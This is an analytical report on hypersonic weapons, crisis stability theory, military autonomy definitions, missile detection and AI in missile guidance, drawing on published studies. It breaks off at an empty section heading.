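# Hypersonic missiles, the B-21 bomber, the Poseidon drone and AI: what is known and what it means for crisis stability

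## Deterrence, crisis stability and levels of autonomy

A strategic weapon is one that can strike an adversary's homeland, its nuclear forces or other assets on which the outcome of a war depends. The United States, China and Russia are fielding new ones. Most of these are hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre within the atmosphere at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) or more. Ballistic missiles also reach such speeds, but they follow a mostly predictable arc. The three countries are also bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into military targeting, warning and command. Strategists still use ideas from the 1950s, when the worry was bombers parked on airfields, to judge whether these developments make war more likely.

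Russia's Avangard is a glide vehicle, which a rocket releases to glide and manoeuvre to its target without an engine. Russia's other systems are the Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile powered by an air-breathing engine for most of its flight; two ballistic missiles, the air-launched Kinzhal and the ground-launched Oreshnik; and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. China has the DF-17 and DF-27, missiles that carry glide vehicles, and has tested an orbital glide weapon. The US Army's Dark Eagle launches a glide vehicle from the ground. The US Navy and Air Force also have hypersonic programmes, and the Air Force is buying the B-21, a stealth bomber.

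### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation in kind, so it works only if the retaliatory weapons can survive the first strike. In American books published in 1946, Bernard Brodie argued that no victory would be worth the retaliation, while William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases", in which a surprise attack on the enemy's nuclear forces could decide the outcome. Michael Gerson recounts this history in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) and credits Borden with identifying the central problem and Brodie with an essential part of the solution.

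Borden's worry was a practical one for the United States because its bombers were vulnerable on the ground. President Eisenhower wanted them airborne at the first notice of hostile Soviet action. He said they could always be recalled, but a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off".

The lasting remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In a foreword to the same volume, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls how the United States developed one. It kept some bombers in the air at all times. It gave up the Atlas and Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive. It replaced them with solid-fuel missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines.

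Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that both sides had reason to fear a first strike. If each country could destroy the other's retaliatory force by shooting first, he wrote, they would be like gunfighters in an old Western duel, and waiting would be the reckless choice. Schelling concluded that weapons able to destroy the other side's striking force are "bad", because they give their owner a reason to shoot first and their target a reason to shoot even sooner. A "good" weapon can only hurt people. On this view, stability requires each country to protect its missiles and leave its cities exposed.

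In 1955, a US government panel led by James Killian foresaw a time when neither superpower could win by surprise attack, and called it a period of "instability" that the United States should try to escape. By the 1960s, official opinion had reversed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were also building forces that could survive an attack, because the Soviets would then have no reason to strike first out of fear.

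Real weapons do not fit neatly into Schelling's two classes. A modern submarine-launched missile is hard to find, which protects its owner's ability to retaliate, but it may also be accurate enough to hit a silo and so threaten the enemy's ability to do the same. A weapon's effect on crisis stability depends on which enemy targets it can reach, how quickly it can reach them, and whether it can survive an attack.

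### Launch on warning

A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the incoming weapons hit. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike when sensors indicate an attack; American officials usually call it "launch under attack". Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* describes the American version as an option to fire land-based missiles after Russia has launched its missiles but before they destroy their targets.

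An intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to reach its target. In that time, crews have to notice the launch, judge whether it is real, reach the president and pass on an order. They are part of nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The president decides alone and, as Lewis notes, cannot take the order back if the alarm proves false. Even routine procedures allow for mistakes. Hayes (2026), summarising a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, lists measures for avoiding errors and for managing those that occur.

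Winnefeld (2019) names two risks with such a tight schedule: a president might fail to answer a real attack, or might answer a false one. The second worry dates from at least 1958, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against armed American bombers flying over the Arctic. Gromyko said that meteors and electronic disturbances made images on Soviet radars too, and that if both sides sent up bombers each time, the crews would meet there and each conclude that war had begun. Inside the White House, William Odom, an officer on the national security staff, argued in 1979 against rapid launch on electronic warning because the warning systems were not good enough (documents published by the National Security Archive, 2019).

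The argument for keeping the option to launch on attack is that it complicates an attacker's plans. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that if American missiles were off alert, Russia could attack them in waves, using satellites to check which silos had survived before firing again. If the missiles were on alert, Russia would have to destroy them all at once, which takes far more warheads, and it could never be sure the silos were still full. In his 1981 nuclear guidance, President Reagan also valued the option as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain". Another essay in War on the Rocks proposes a middle course, "decide under attack", in which the president would act on evidence of an attack and not on warning alone.

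The dispute is partly about submarines. If enough of them would survive at sea, the president could still retaliate after losing the silos, so there would be less to gain from launching quickly, but the danger of a false alarm would remain. Admiral Arleigh Burke made this argument for Polaris in the 1950s, saying that survivable forces would "gain time to think in periods of tension".

### A rule for striking first

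Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. A short calculation shows what it depends on.

Suppose a leader believes, with probability p, that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first costs F, because some enemy weapons will survive and come back. Absorbing the enemy's first strike costs S, which is normally more. Peace costs nothing. A leader who strikes pays F for certain. A leader who waits pays S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so waiting has an expected cost of p × S. Striking first is the cheaper choice when F is less than p × S, which is to say when

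p > F/S.

If F = 80 and S = 100, in any units, the threshold is 0.8, so the leader would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. If the enemy then deploys a weapon that can wreck the leader's missiles and command posts at the outset, and S rises to 160, the threshold drops to 0.5. Striking first is no more attractive than before, since F is still 80, but waiting has become worse. If the leader puts the chance of attack at 0.6, the expected loss from waiting rises from 60 to 96, so a leader who would have waited before would now strike.

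Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked out this threshold and called it the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) gives a more general version, in which peace can have a value too. The threshold is the gap between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and suffering the first strike. Setting peace at zero gives F/S. The general form matters when "peace" means losing a conventional war. If not striking already means a loss of 40, then with F = 80 and S = 100 the threshold falls from 0.8 to 40/60, or about 0.67, so a leader with less to lose needs less evidence of a coming attack to strike first.

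Ellsberg's own example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy them without warning, so despite appearing to strengthen deterrence, they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first. They would add a good deal to the damage an American first strike could do. In the terms above, Soviet F would hardly change, Soviet S would rise sharply and American F would fall, so both countries' thresholds would drop. Submarines do the opposite, since they raise the enemy's F without helping their owner much in a first strike (as long as their missiles are too inaccurate to hit silos).

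The two thresholds also interact. Each side's p is a guess about the other's intentions, and a country whose rival has a low threshold has good reason to expect an attack. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Ellsberg thought the interaction mattered most when both critical risks were low.

RAND analysts later built larger models on the same comparison. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the superpower forces of the day. They also found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more. They worried that an attacker might use missile defences to stop the few missiles that survived its first strike, which lowers F. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded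 that nationwide defences deployed by either superpower would generally erode stability.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers one decision-maker with two choices and known costs. Ellsberg acknowledged this and called the scheme "a machine for asking useful questions", not one for giving answers. Leaders may misjudge the other side's costs, act on impulse or lose control of subordinates. To these problems James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson, adds bad advice, misperception and poor communication, which analysts neglected partly because silo hardness and missile accuracy were much easier to measure. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, tried to model the human reasoning that could lead to a first strike.

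A frightened government also has choices between waiting and all-out attack. It can raise its alert level, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast. Dispersing bombers or mobile missiles helps them survive, but it may look to the enemy like preparation for war and can make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Acton also thinks a state that fears a nuclear attack is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons, to scare its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike it could not carry out.

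A deeper objection is that wars start over politics and rarely because of force postures. Acton accepts this and claims only that once a crisis has become severe, for whatever reason, no one should feel pressure to shoot first. Other strategists have argued that some instability is useful because Moscow would have been less inclined to attack Western Europe if it had believed the United States could disarm it. The threshold rule cannot resolve this disagreement because it applies only once a crisis exists and does not account for how often crises occur.

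Chinese writers often define strategic stability partly in terms of balance and symmetry, and some doubt that the concept fits the unequal relationship between China and the United States. But the arithmetic still applies to unequal countries, because each has its own F and S. The weaker one may well have the lower threshold.

During the early Cold War, only nuclear weapons could plausibly destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Acton argues that any present-day account must also cover precise conventional weapons, including gliding ones, and that fear of them can matter whether or not it is technically justified. Three more terms are therefore needed. Warhead ambiguity is uncertainty about whether an incoming weapon is nuclear or conventional. Target ambiguity is uncertainty about what it will hit. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems, so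 that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Any of these could raise a leader's estimate of p when no nuclear attack is coming.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Software can affect the same quantities. A program that interprets radar or satellite data helps determine p, and one that finds hidden missile launchers lowers F for its owner and raises S for the country that hid them. People use "automated", "autonomous" and "AI" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter for what a given weapon can do.

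Automated systems follow fixed rules. A thermostat turns on the heating below a set temperature, and a classical autopilot holds a missile on a preset course. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input after activation. A simple robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it covers the floor on its own, turning when it bumps into a chair. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is also autonomous. Since the early 1990s, it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by homing on their signals, which does not require software that learns.

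AI here means software that learns from data or performs tasks such as recognition, prediction and planning, as when a phone groups photographs by face. The Harpy is autonomous but does not need AI, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports a US defence official as saying that not all autonomous weapons will use it. The small drones with which Ukraine struck Russian airfields in June 2025 used AI without being fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that onboard computer vision helped them identify and prioritise targets, while human operators still made the final selection on their screens.

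### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by a person's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system can begin without approval, but a person supervises and can stop the action. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

Since 2012 the Pentagon has used three categories of weapon autonomy, now set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can override. These are American terms, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no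 agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American wording may change because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

The dividing line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is whether a person or the weapon selects the target. With a "fire and forget" missile, a pilot picks out an enemy ship and launches, and the missile's seeker then finds the ship and corrects the course without further help. The Pentagon counts this as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use the missile in a way that makes the chosen ship the only likely target in view when the seeker switches on. The missile controls its path, but people chose the ship and decided to attack. The same is true of a hypersonic weapon that steers itself for thousands of kilometres towards coordinates an officer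 entered, however sophisticated its steering.

The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as any tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a formation scatters before the drone swarm sent to attack it arrives. It is unclear whether the directive would allow the drones to search for the individual tanks.

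Policy also matters as much as engineering in determining a weapon's level of autonomy. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack, which puts the human back in the loop. By contrast, Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U drone as able to find, select and strike targets without an operator.

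It is useful to ask which action a human controls in any system, because a person may control the launch but nothing that happens afterwards. For nuclear weapons, the decision to use them draws the most attention. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed human control over that decision, but the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions behind the pledges. Requiring human approval also does not guarantee independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, and a president with a few minutes to assess a computer's warning would have little chance to correct for it.

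## How hypersonic missiles fly and how much warning they leave

The time a president has to respond depends on how high a missile flies and which sensors can detect it at that height. Its top speed matters less than news reports tend to suggest. Long-range ballistic warheads, glide vehicles and hypersonic cruise missiles all exceed Mach 5 (about 1.5 kilometres per second) but follow very different paths.

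### Three flights

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes and falls away, and the warhead then coasts through space. The warhead climbs more than 1,000 km on the most fuel-efficient path to a target 8,100 km away. Gravity is the only force acting on it in space, so anyone who tracks it for a short time can work out roughly where it will land.

A glide vehicle starts out on the same kind of rocket. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, divided its flight into six phases: boost, ballistic, re-entry, pull-up, glide and terminal. They modelled the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. In their model, the glider coasts above the atmosphere after the rocket burns out, then falls back in at about 7 km/s. It pulls out of its dive, losing about 1 km/s. Ten minutes after launch, it is 3,100 km from the launch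 site, flying almost level at a height of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s. Thrusters steer a glider in space, and aerodynamic controls take over in thicker air (*Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control*, 2026). Near the target, the modelled glider rolls upside down so that its lift pulls it towards the ground.

A hypersonic cruise missile can stay in the atmosphere for its whole flight. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) reconstructs the last test of the American X-51A, in 2013. A B-52 bomber dropped the X-51A from an altitude of 12 to 15 km, and it fell for four seconds before a rocket booster fired. The booster burned for less than half a minute and took the X-51A to 19 km and nearly Mach 5. Its scramjet engine then ran for three and a half minutes on 120 kg of fuel.

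A scramjet burns fuel in air that is still moving through the engine faster than sound. It takes its oxygen from the atmosphere, which saves weight, but it cannot start below about Mach 4, so the missile needs a booster to reach that speed. In an engine the size of the X-51A's, the fuel has less than a millisecond to mix, ignite and finish burning before the air leaves the combustion chamber. Jet-type fuels stop giving useful thrust above Mach 7 or 8. Scramjet missiles therefore usually take longer than gliders to cover the same distance, even though the engine keeps them from slowing down on the way.

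### Lift, drag and heat

The air that holds a glider up also slows it down. Its lift-to-drag ratio is the lift it gets for each unit of drag. An ordinary subsonic aircraft can have a ratio of 15 to 20. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) used Pentagon flight data to estimate the HTV-2's ratio at 2.6.

The ratio determines how quickly a glider loses speed. In level flight, lift has to support the glider's weight, less the part that its speed around the curved Earth already offsets. (At about 8 km/s it would be in orbit and need no lift.) Dividing the lift by the lift-to-drag ratio gives the drag, so the glider slows at a rate of

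g × (1 − v²/64) ÷ (L/D),

where v is its speed in km/s, g is 9.8 m/s² and L/D is the ratio. With a ratio of 2.6, a glider at 6 km/s loses about 100 metres per second every minute. At 3 km/s it loses nearly 200, because less of its weight is offset and it needs more lift. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

A slower glider also has to fly lower, where the air is dense enough to hold it up. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) gives typical glide heights of 38 km at Mach 10 and 28 km at Mach 5.

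Heating rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a vehicle at Mach 6 heats up about eight times as fast as one at Mach 3. Designers can limit the heat by having the vehicle fly more slowly or less far. Wright and Tracy think the United States has done this by focusing on gliders that stay below about Mach 12 and travel up to a couple of thousand kilometres.

### Are gliders faster?

The common claim that a glide vehicle arrives much sooner than a ballistic warhead can rest on comparing launches from different distances. In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that a ballistic missile would take roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that", depending on its design and where it was launched. Tracy and Wright pointed out that the shorter time assumed a launch much closer to the United States, and a ballistic missile fired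 from there would also arrive sooner.

The comparison used the same rocket and a 1,000 kg vehicle for each weapon. The glider took about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States, while a ballistic warhead on the most fuel-efficient path took about 30. But a ballistic missile can also fly a depressed trajectory, in which the rocket turns sharply towards the horizon while it is still burning and sends the warhead along a lower, shorter arc. A warhead on this trajectory arrived slightly before the glider. Both routes are shorter than the fuel-efficient path, but air drag slows the glider for much of its flight.

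Assuming that both vehicles weighed the same favoured the glider, because a modern nuclear warhead can weigh 500 kg or less. With that load, the ballistic missile could cover 8,500 km in about 21 minutes on a depressed trajectory, though flying this way somewhat reduces its range or payload. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also states that gliders do not travel faster than ballistic warheads.

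The Pentagon's main reply was that intercontinental flight time was the wrong test. Michael White, then its director for hypersonics research, accepted the flight-time calculations in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021), but said that nobody was building gliders to save five or ten minutes. American programmes were for regional wars, where the alternative was often a subsonic cruise missile. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Hypersonics Director Rebuts The Critics* (2021), White said that a hypersonic weapon could cut a two-hour flight to 12 minutes.

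That is a large difference, but ballistic missiles can produce it too. Wright and Tracy's 2023 paper compared regional gliders with manoeuvrable re-entry vehicles, warheads that fly most of the way ballistically and steer only as they re-enter the atmosphere. Over 2,000 to 3,000 km, a glider that had slowed to Mach 5 before its final dive took about 30 per cent longer than a manoeuvrable warhead on a moderately depressed path. The warhead needed a heavier missile, by 35 to 50 per cent if the two vehicles weighed the same. The gap in flight time was much smaller for gliders still flying at Mach 9 when they dived.

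Critics also objected to the choice of the HTV-2, an old design that never completed a full test flight. Tracy answered that he had seen no evidence that newer gliders were much better. A higher lift-to-drag ratio would increase range, but Wright and Tracy found that for regional gliders it hardly changed the time needed to reach a given target, because a glider with less drag could start at a lower speed and still cover the distance.

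### What turning gains and costs

White argued more convincingly that a glider's "key attribute" is the uncertainty about its path. Tracy and Wright agreed that a glider can follow routes that a ballistic missile cannot, at speeds that ordinary cruise missiles cannot reach. It can also fly beneath some defences. American interceptors that work in space, including the Ground-Based Interceptors in Alaska, cannot engage a target below about 100 km. THAAD, a shorter-range system, works down to about 40 km, and gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly lower than that. Patriot interceptors work below 40 km but protect only a small area around the target.

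Turning shortens a glider's range, however. The glider banks so that some of its lift pushes it sideways. With less lift holding it up, it sinks into denser air, where drag is greater. At 4 km/s, changing direction by 25 degrees means gaining a sideways speed of 1.7 km/s, which is itself hypersonic. Wright and Tracy calculated the effect for a glider at Mach 10 that turns 30 degrees and then turns back to its original heading. The manoeuvre shifts its path sideways by only about 100 km, but cuts its total glide distance from 985 km to 565 km.

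It also leaves the glider travelling at 1.9 km/s, a little over Mach 6. According to an estimate from the same source, a glider needs to begin its dive at about Mach 10 to evade the newest Patriot interceptor. A weapon that swerves to get around one defence may therefore arrive slowly enough for another to hit it. A hypersonic cruise missile can turn more easily during the atmospheric part of its flight, but it is too slow to evade Patriot in this way.

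### How far a radar can see

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low objects. A standard rule of thumb, which allows for some bending of the waves in the air, puts the horizon of a radar on the ground at

distance in km = 4.12 × √(target's height in metres).

A glider at 40 km comes into view about 820 km away. At a steady 3 km/s, it would cover that distance in just over four and a half minutes. Drag would add about a minute.

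Real radars may detect the glider even later, because hills can block the beam and many radars do not scan down to the horizon. A radar that scanned no lower than three degrees above the horizon would first detect this glider at about 490 km. Wright and Tracy use a detection range of about 400 km or longer for regional gliders. At 400 km, the defender would have two to three minutes of warning.

A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up is visible from much further away, about 3,700 km by plain geometry. The rule gives 4,120 km, but it overstates the distance for objects this high. On an 8,100 km flight, a radar at the target could see the warhead soon after the top of its arc, with more than ten minutes left before impact. Radars closer to the launch site would see either weapon earlier, unless the glider flew around them.

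The contrast is much weaker for a depressed trajectory. A warhead 200 km up and moving at 7 km/s comes into the radar's view about 1,600 km away and covers that distance in less than four minutes, so the radar gives no more warning of it than of the slower glider. A cruise missile at 20 km stays hidden until it is about 580 km away, but at Mach 5 it is slow enough to take another six and a half minutes to arrive.

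### What satellites add

A country whose satellites detect the launch gets more warning than these radar times. Since the 1970s, the United States and Russia have had satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust. Intercontinental gliders are launched on the same rockets as ballistic missiles, so their launches are just as bright. In the 25-minute flight that Tracy and Wright modelled, a country with working satellites would know about the launch about 20 minutes before impact, even if its radars detected the glider only at the end.

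It is harder to settle whether satellites can also follow the glide. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler 2024) quotes Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, as saying that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracks from high orbit. Tracy and Wright replied that officials were misleading people by comparing a glider with a rocket plume. Detection depends on whether the glider is bright enough for the sensor to pick up.

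They calculated how much air friction would heat the HTV-2's surface and how much infrared light the surface would give off towards a satellite overhead. They then compared this with public estimates of what two American satellite systems can detect, the older Defense Support Program (DSP) and the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). A glider starting at 6 km/s would be visible to DSP for the first 19 minutes of its glide, in which it covers about three-quarters of its maximum glide range, and to SBIRS for almost the whole glide.

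Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, simulated the airflow around the same shape and found serious errors in this part of Tracy and Wright's work. To reach a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, the glider had to fly with its nose tilted up by 14 degrees, which shields its upper surface from the oncoming air. Tracy and Wright's temperatures implied a tilt of only 5.5 degrees, at which the ratio would be 0.4 and the glider could not stay up. Their heating formula also overestimated temperatures. When Candler and Leyva corrected the drag as well, the glider flew in thinner air, at about 57 km instead of 50, and was even dimmer.

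The table gives the brightness of a glider at 6 km/s in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power emitted in a given direction. Each system has its own column because the two detect different infrared bands.

| | DSP band | SBIRS band |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | 370 |
| Candler and Leyva, at 50 km | 4.9 | 29 |
| Candler and Leyva, at 57 km | 2.95 | 22.1 |
| Estimated minimum for detection | 20 | 6 |

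In a response published under the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) welcomed the new data and noted that the lower figures were still above the minimum for modern American sensors. They also said that the simulation disagreed with an earlier one of the same glider, and that nobody had explained why.

On Candler and Leyva's figures, DSP would miss the glider but SBIRS would still detect it. The glider would be about four times as bright as the minimum SBIRS can detect, compared with about 60 times in Tracy and Wright's original estimate. That minimum is uncertain because it comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical system similar to SBIRS. Candler and Leyva also found that gliders grow dimmer as they slow down, so regional weapons should be harder to see than the HTV-2. According to Defense Daily, a CSIS study takes the more cautious view that both satellite systems can see the booster but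 may not be sensitive enough to track the glide.

Detecting a glider is also easier than guiding an interceptor to it. White said that detection was "necessary but not nearly sufficient", since a defender who loses sight of a turning glider cannot calculate where it has gone. Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space* describes HBTSS, a newer type of American satellite that must produce tracks precise enough to steer interceptors. According to Defense One's *New report urges US to look beyond cheap low-earth satellites* (2023), CSIS recommended adding aircraft, drones and satellites in higher orbits to the cheap low-orbit ones. Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, is meant to track gliders, among other things.

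Tracy thought the existing satellites were good enough for a country that only wants to know a missile is coming, but they cannot show early on what it will hit. At the start of its glide, an HTV-2 could reach targets across an area thousands of kilometres long, and this area shrinks only as the glider loses speed. Tracy and Wright expected SBIRS to lose track of the glider once it had slowed to 1.6 km/s. At that point it could still veer off by up to 200 km or fly on for another 400 km, threatening an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

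## Machine learning in missile guidance and target recognition

A hypersonic glider does not need AI to make the turns that hide its destination. Engineers steered missiles with gyroscopes and fixed rules long before machine learning was practical. Researchers now hope that machine-learning software will let a missile adjust to conditions its planners did not foresee, such as a target that has moved or a control fin that has warped in the heat. Nearly all the public evidence that it can do so comes from computer simulations.

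### What guidance does without AI

A guided missile has to keep track of its own position, plan a path and steer along it. If the target may have moved, the missile also has to recognise it.

To track its position, the missile carries accelerometers and gyroscopes. A computer adds up the measured accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speeds to get the position. This is inertial navigation. Nobody can jam it, but small errors build up. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount b, the position error after a time t is roughly

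½ × b × t².

An error of 0.001 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the missile 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten. Better instruments reduce this drift, and satellite navigation corrects it while the signal gets through. *Northrop Grumman Hypersonic Navigation System Exceeds Rocket Test Milestones* (Oxford, 2025) reports that a new inertial unit worked without GPS on a sounding rocket, a small research rocket.

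The United States is designing most of its hypersonic weapons to carry conventional warheads, so the Congressional Research Service expects them to need greater accuracy than Russian and Chinese ones. An error of 180 metres would make a conventional warhead miss its target but would hardly matter in most nuclear strikes.

Planners can work out the path before launch. Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, a paper for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, notes that computers pre-programme much of a glider's manoeuvring. In flight, an autopilot compares the turn it commanded with the turn the instruments measure, and moves the fins to correct any difference. It adjusts its settings for speed and height using a table that engineers compile in advance.

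A missile can home in on a moving target without machine learning. If the bearing to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and target will collide, so the missile turns to stop the bearing from changing. A target that cannot move, such as a silo, does not need to be recognized, because its coordinates are enough.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, designed the glide body that the US Army and Navy share. Its *A4H Abstract* (2021) describes today's hypersonic vehicles as "already autonomous". Sandia sees their main weakness as their limited ability to perceive and adapt to their surroundings.

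### What learning could add

One attraction of machine learning is that it could speed up planning. When Sandia National Laboratories announced a university research coalition in 2019, it said that a hypersonic test launch took weeks to plan and that AI and autonomy might cut this to minutes for deployed weapons. Software that can replan in flight might also route a missile around a newly discovered radar. Learned steering might keep a missile under control if it is damaged or meets air flows its designers did not expect. Several missiles might also coordinate their routes to arrive together.

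Recognising moving targets would matter most for crisis stability, because a weapon that could find a mobile missile launcher after it had moved would make striking first less risky.

Most of the guidance studies use reinforcement learning. A program controls a simulated missile, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Many thousands of runs produce a neural network, a large set of numbers that converts sensor readings into commands. Training is slow, but the finished network runs quickly, which suits a vehicle that covers more than a kilometre every second.

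### A ladder of evidence

Claims about AI in missiles rest on three levels of evidence. A simulation shows that an idea can work if the simulated physics is right. A flight test adds real air, heat and vibration, though usually on a route the engineers chose. A fielded weapon is one that a military has accepted and issued to its forces. With flight tests and fielded weapons, outsiders can rarely tell whether the learned software was responsible for the missile's performance.

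On 3 October 2026, North Korea launched a missile that flew more than 700 km. State media said that AI had adjusted the trajectory, and Kim Jong Un's sister said there was "no way to avoid" such an attack. South Korea's defence ministry replied that allied defences could have intercepted it, according to the AFP report in New Vision, *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026). The flight belongs on the second rung, but the claim about AI does not. Radar can show that a missile changed course but not what kind of software gave the command, and missiles without AI also change course at low altitude.

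### Sandia's programme

Sandia National Laboratories spent $40 million of its own research money on the Autonomy for Hypersonics campaign, which ran for seven years and ended in 2024. Sandia's *Catch me if you can?* reports that other agencies have provided more than $40 million to continue the work.

*Autonomy for Hypersonics* (McEntire, 2021) lists Sandia's projects. One used reinforcement learning to steer a vehicle over areas where its sensors would get the most useful readings, which reduces uncertainty about its position. Another trained neural networks on synthetic images to recognise targets. A third, defensive project studied how a team of slower vehicles could cooperate to stop a hypersonic attacker. Sandia also tested a working control system in a hypersonic wind tunnel, which is more demanding than a simulation but is not a flight test.

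Sandia researchers planned to test each technology in simulation, then on a slow aircraft, and then on a hypersonic sounding rocket. Students built small drones to test the software at low speed, according to AFCEA's *Students in Sandia Program Evaluate Autonomy and AI for Hypersonic Applications*.

The work that got furthest was less exotic. *Progress at Sandia for the DoD Common Hypersonic Boost Glide Vehicle* (Burns, Helmich and McEntire, 2020) lists what the campaign had given a military programme: methods for dividing work among the control surfaces, better autopilot settings, and tools for planning and simulating flights quickly. A year later Sandia said that a mission planner and some control algorithms had moved to customer-funded test flights. That puts them on or near the second rung, but they sound like conventional optimisation, and neither document says that they use neural networks.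 Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy for Advanced Flight Systems* still lists changing a hypersonic trajectory in flight as current research.

### A learned autopilot against a standard one

Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, simulated the last seconds of an interceptor missile's attempt to stop a hypersonic weapon flying at 3 to 4 km/s. The interceptor had to pass within 25 centimetres of the weapon to count as a hit.

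Gaudet ran 5,000 simulated engagements with each of three controllers: a standard autopilot, the same autopilot with a neural network adjusting its settings in flight, and a neural network that controlled the fins directly. In all three, an ordinary homing rule decided which way to turn, so the learning affected only how well the interceptor carried out the turn. The table gives the percentage of hits for each.

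| Condition | Standard autopilot | Learned adjustment | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, no evasion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small errors, evading attacker | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Same, with larger aerodynamic errors | 60 | 70 | 84 |
| Same as second row, attacker turns twice as hard | 52 | 53 | 83 |
| Same as second row, attacker weaves once a second | 24 | 30 | 88 |
| Same as second row, ten times the seeker distortion | 11 | 15 | 27 |

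The "small errors" are aerodynamic forces that differ from the design values by up to 10 per cent and a slight bending of signals as they pass through the interceptor's nose cover. Learning gave an advantage only when real conditions differed from those in the engineers' table, because with perfect information there was nothing to improve.

A standard interceptor hits its target 70 per cent of the time, and one with the learned controller hits 95 per cent of the time. If misses are independent, two standard interceptors fired at the same target both miss 9 per cent of the time, and three all miss about 3 per cent of the time. It therefore takes between two and three standard interceptors to match the 5 per cent miss rate of a single interceptor with the learned controller.

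The learned controller also outperformed the standard autopilot against manoeuvres that Gaudet had left out of its training. It hit 92 per cent of attackers that varied the rhythm of their weaving, while the autopilot hit 58 per cent. But the simulation gave every interceptor the attacker's exact relative velocity, which a real interceptor would have to estimate. The standard autopilot was also a textbook design that Gaudet tuned for the comparison, so the learned controller may not outperform the software in an actual interceptor. The study is careful, but it belongs on the first rung.

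### Chinese studies and the headlines about them

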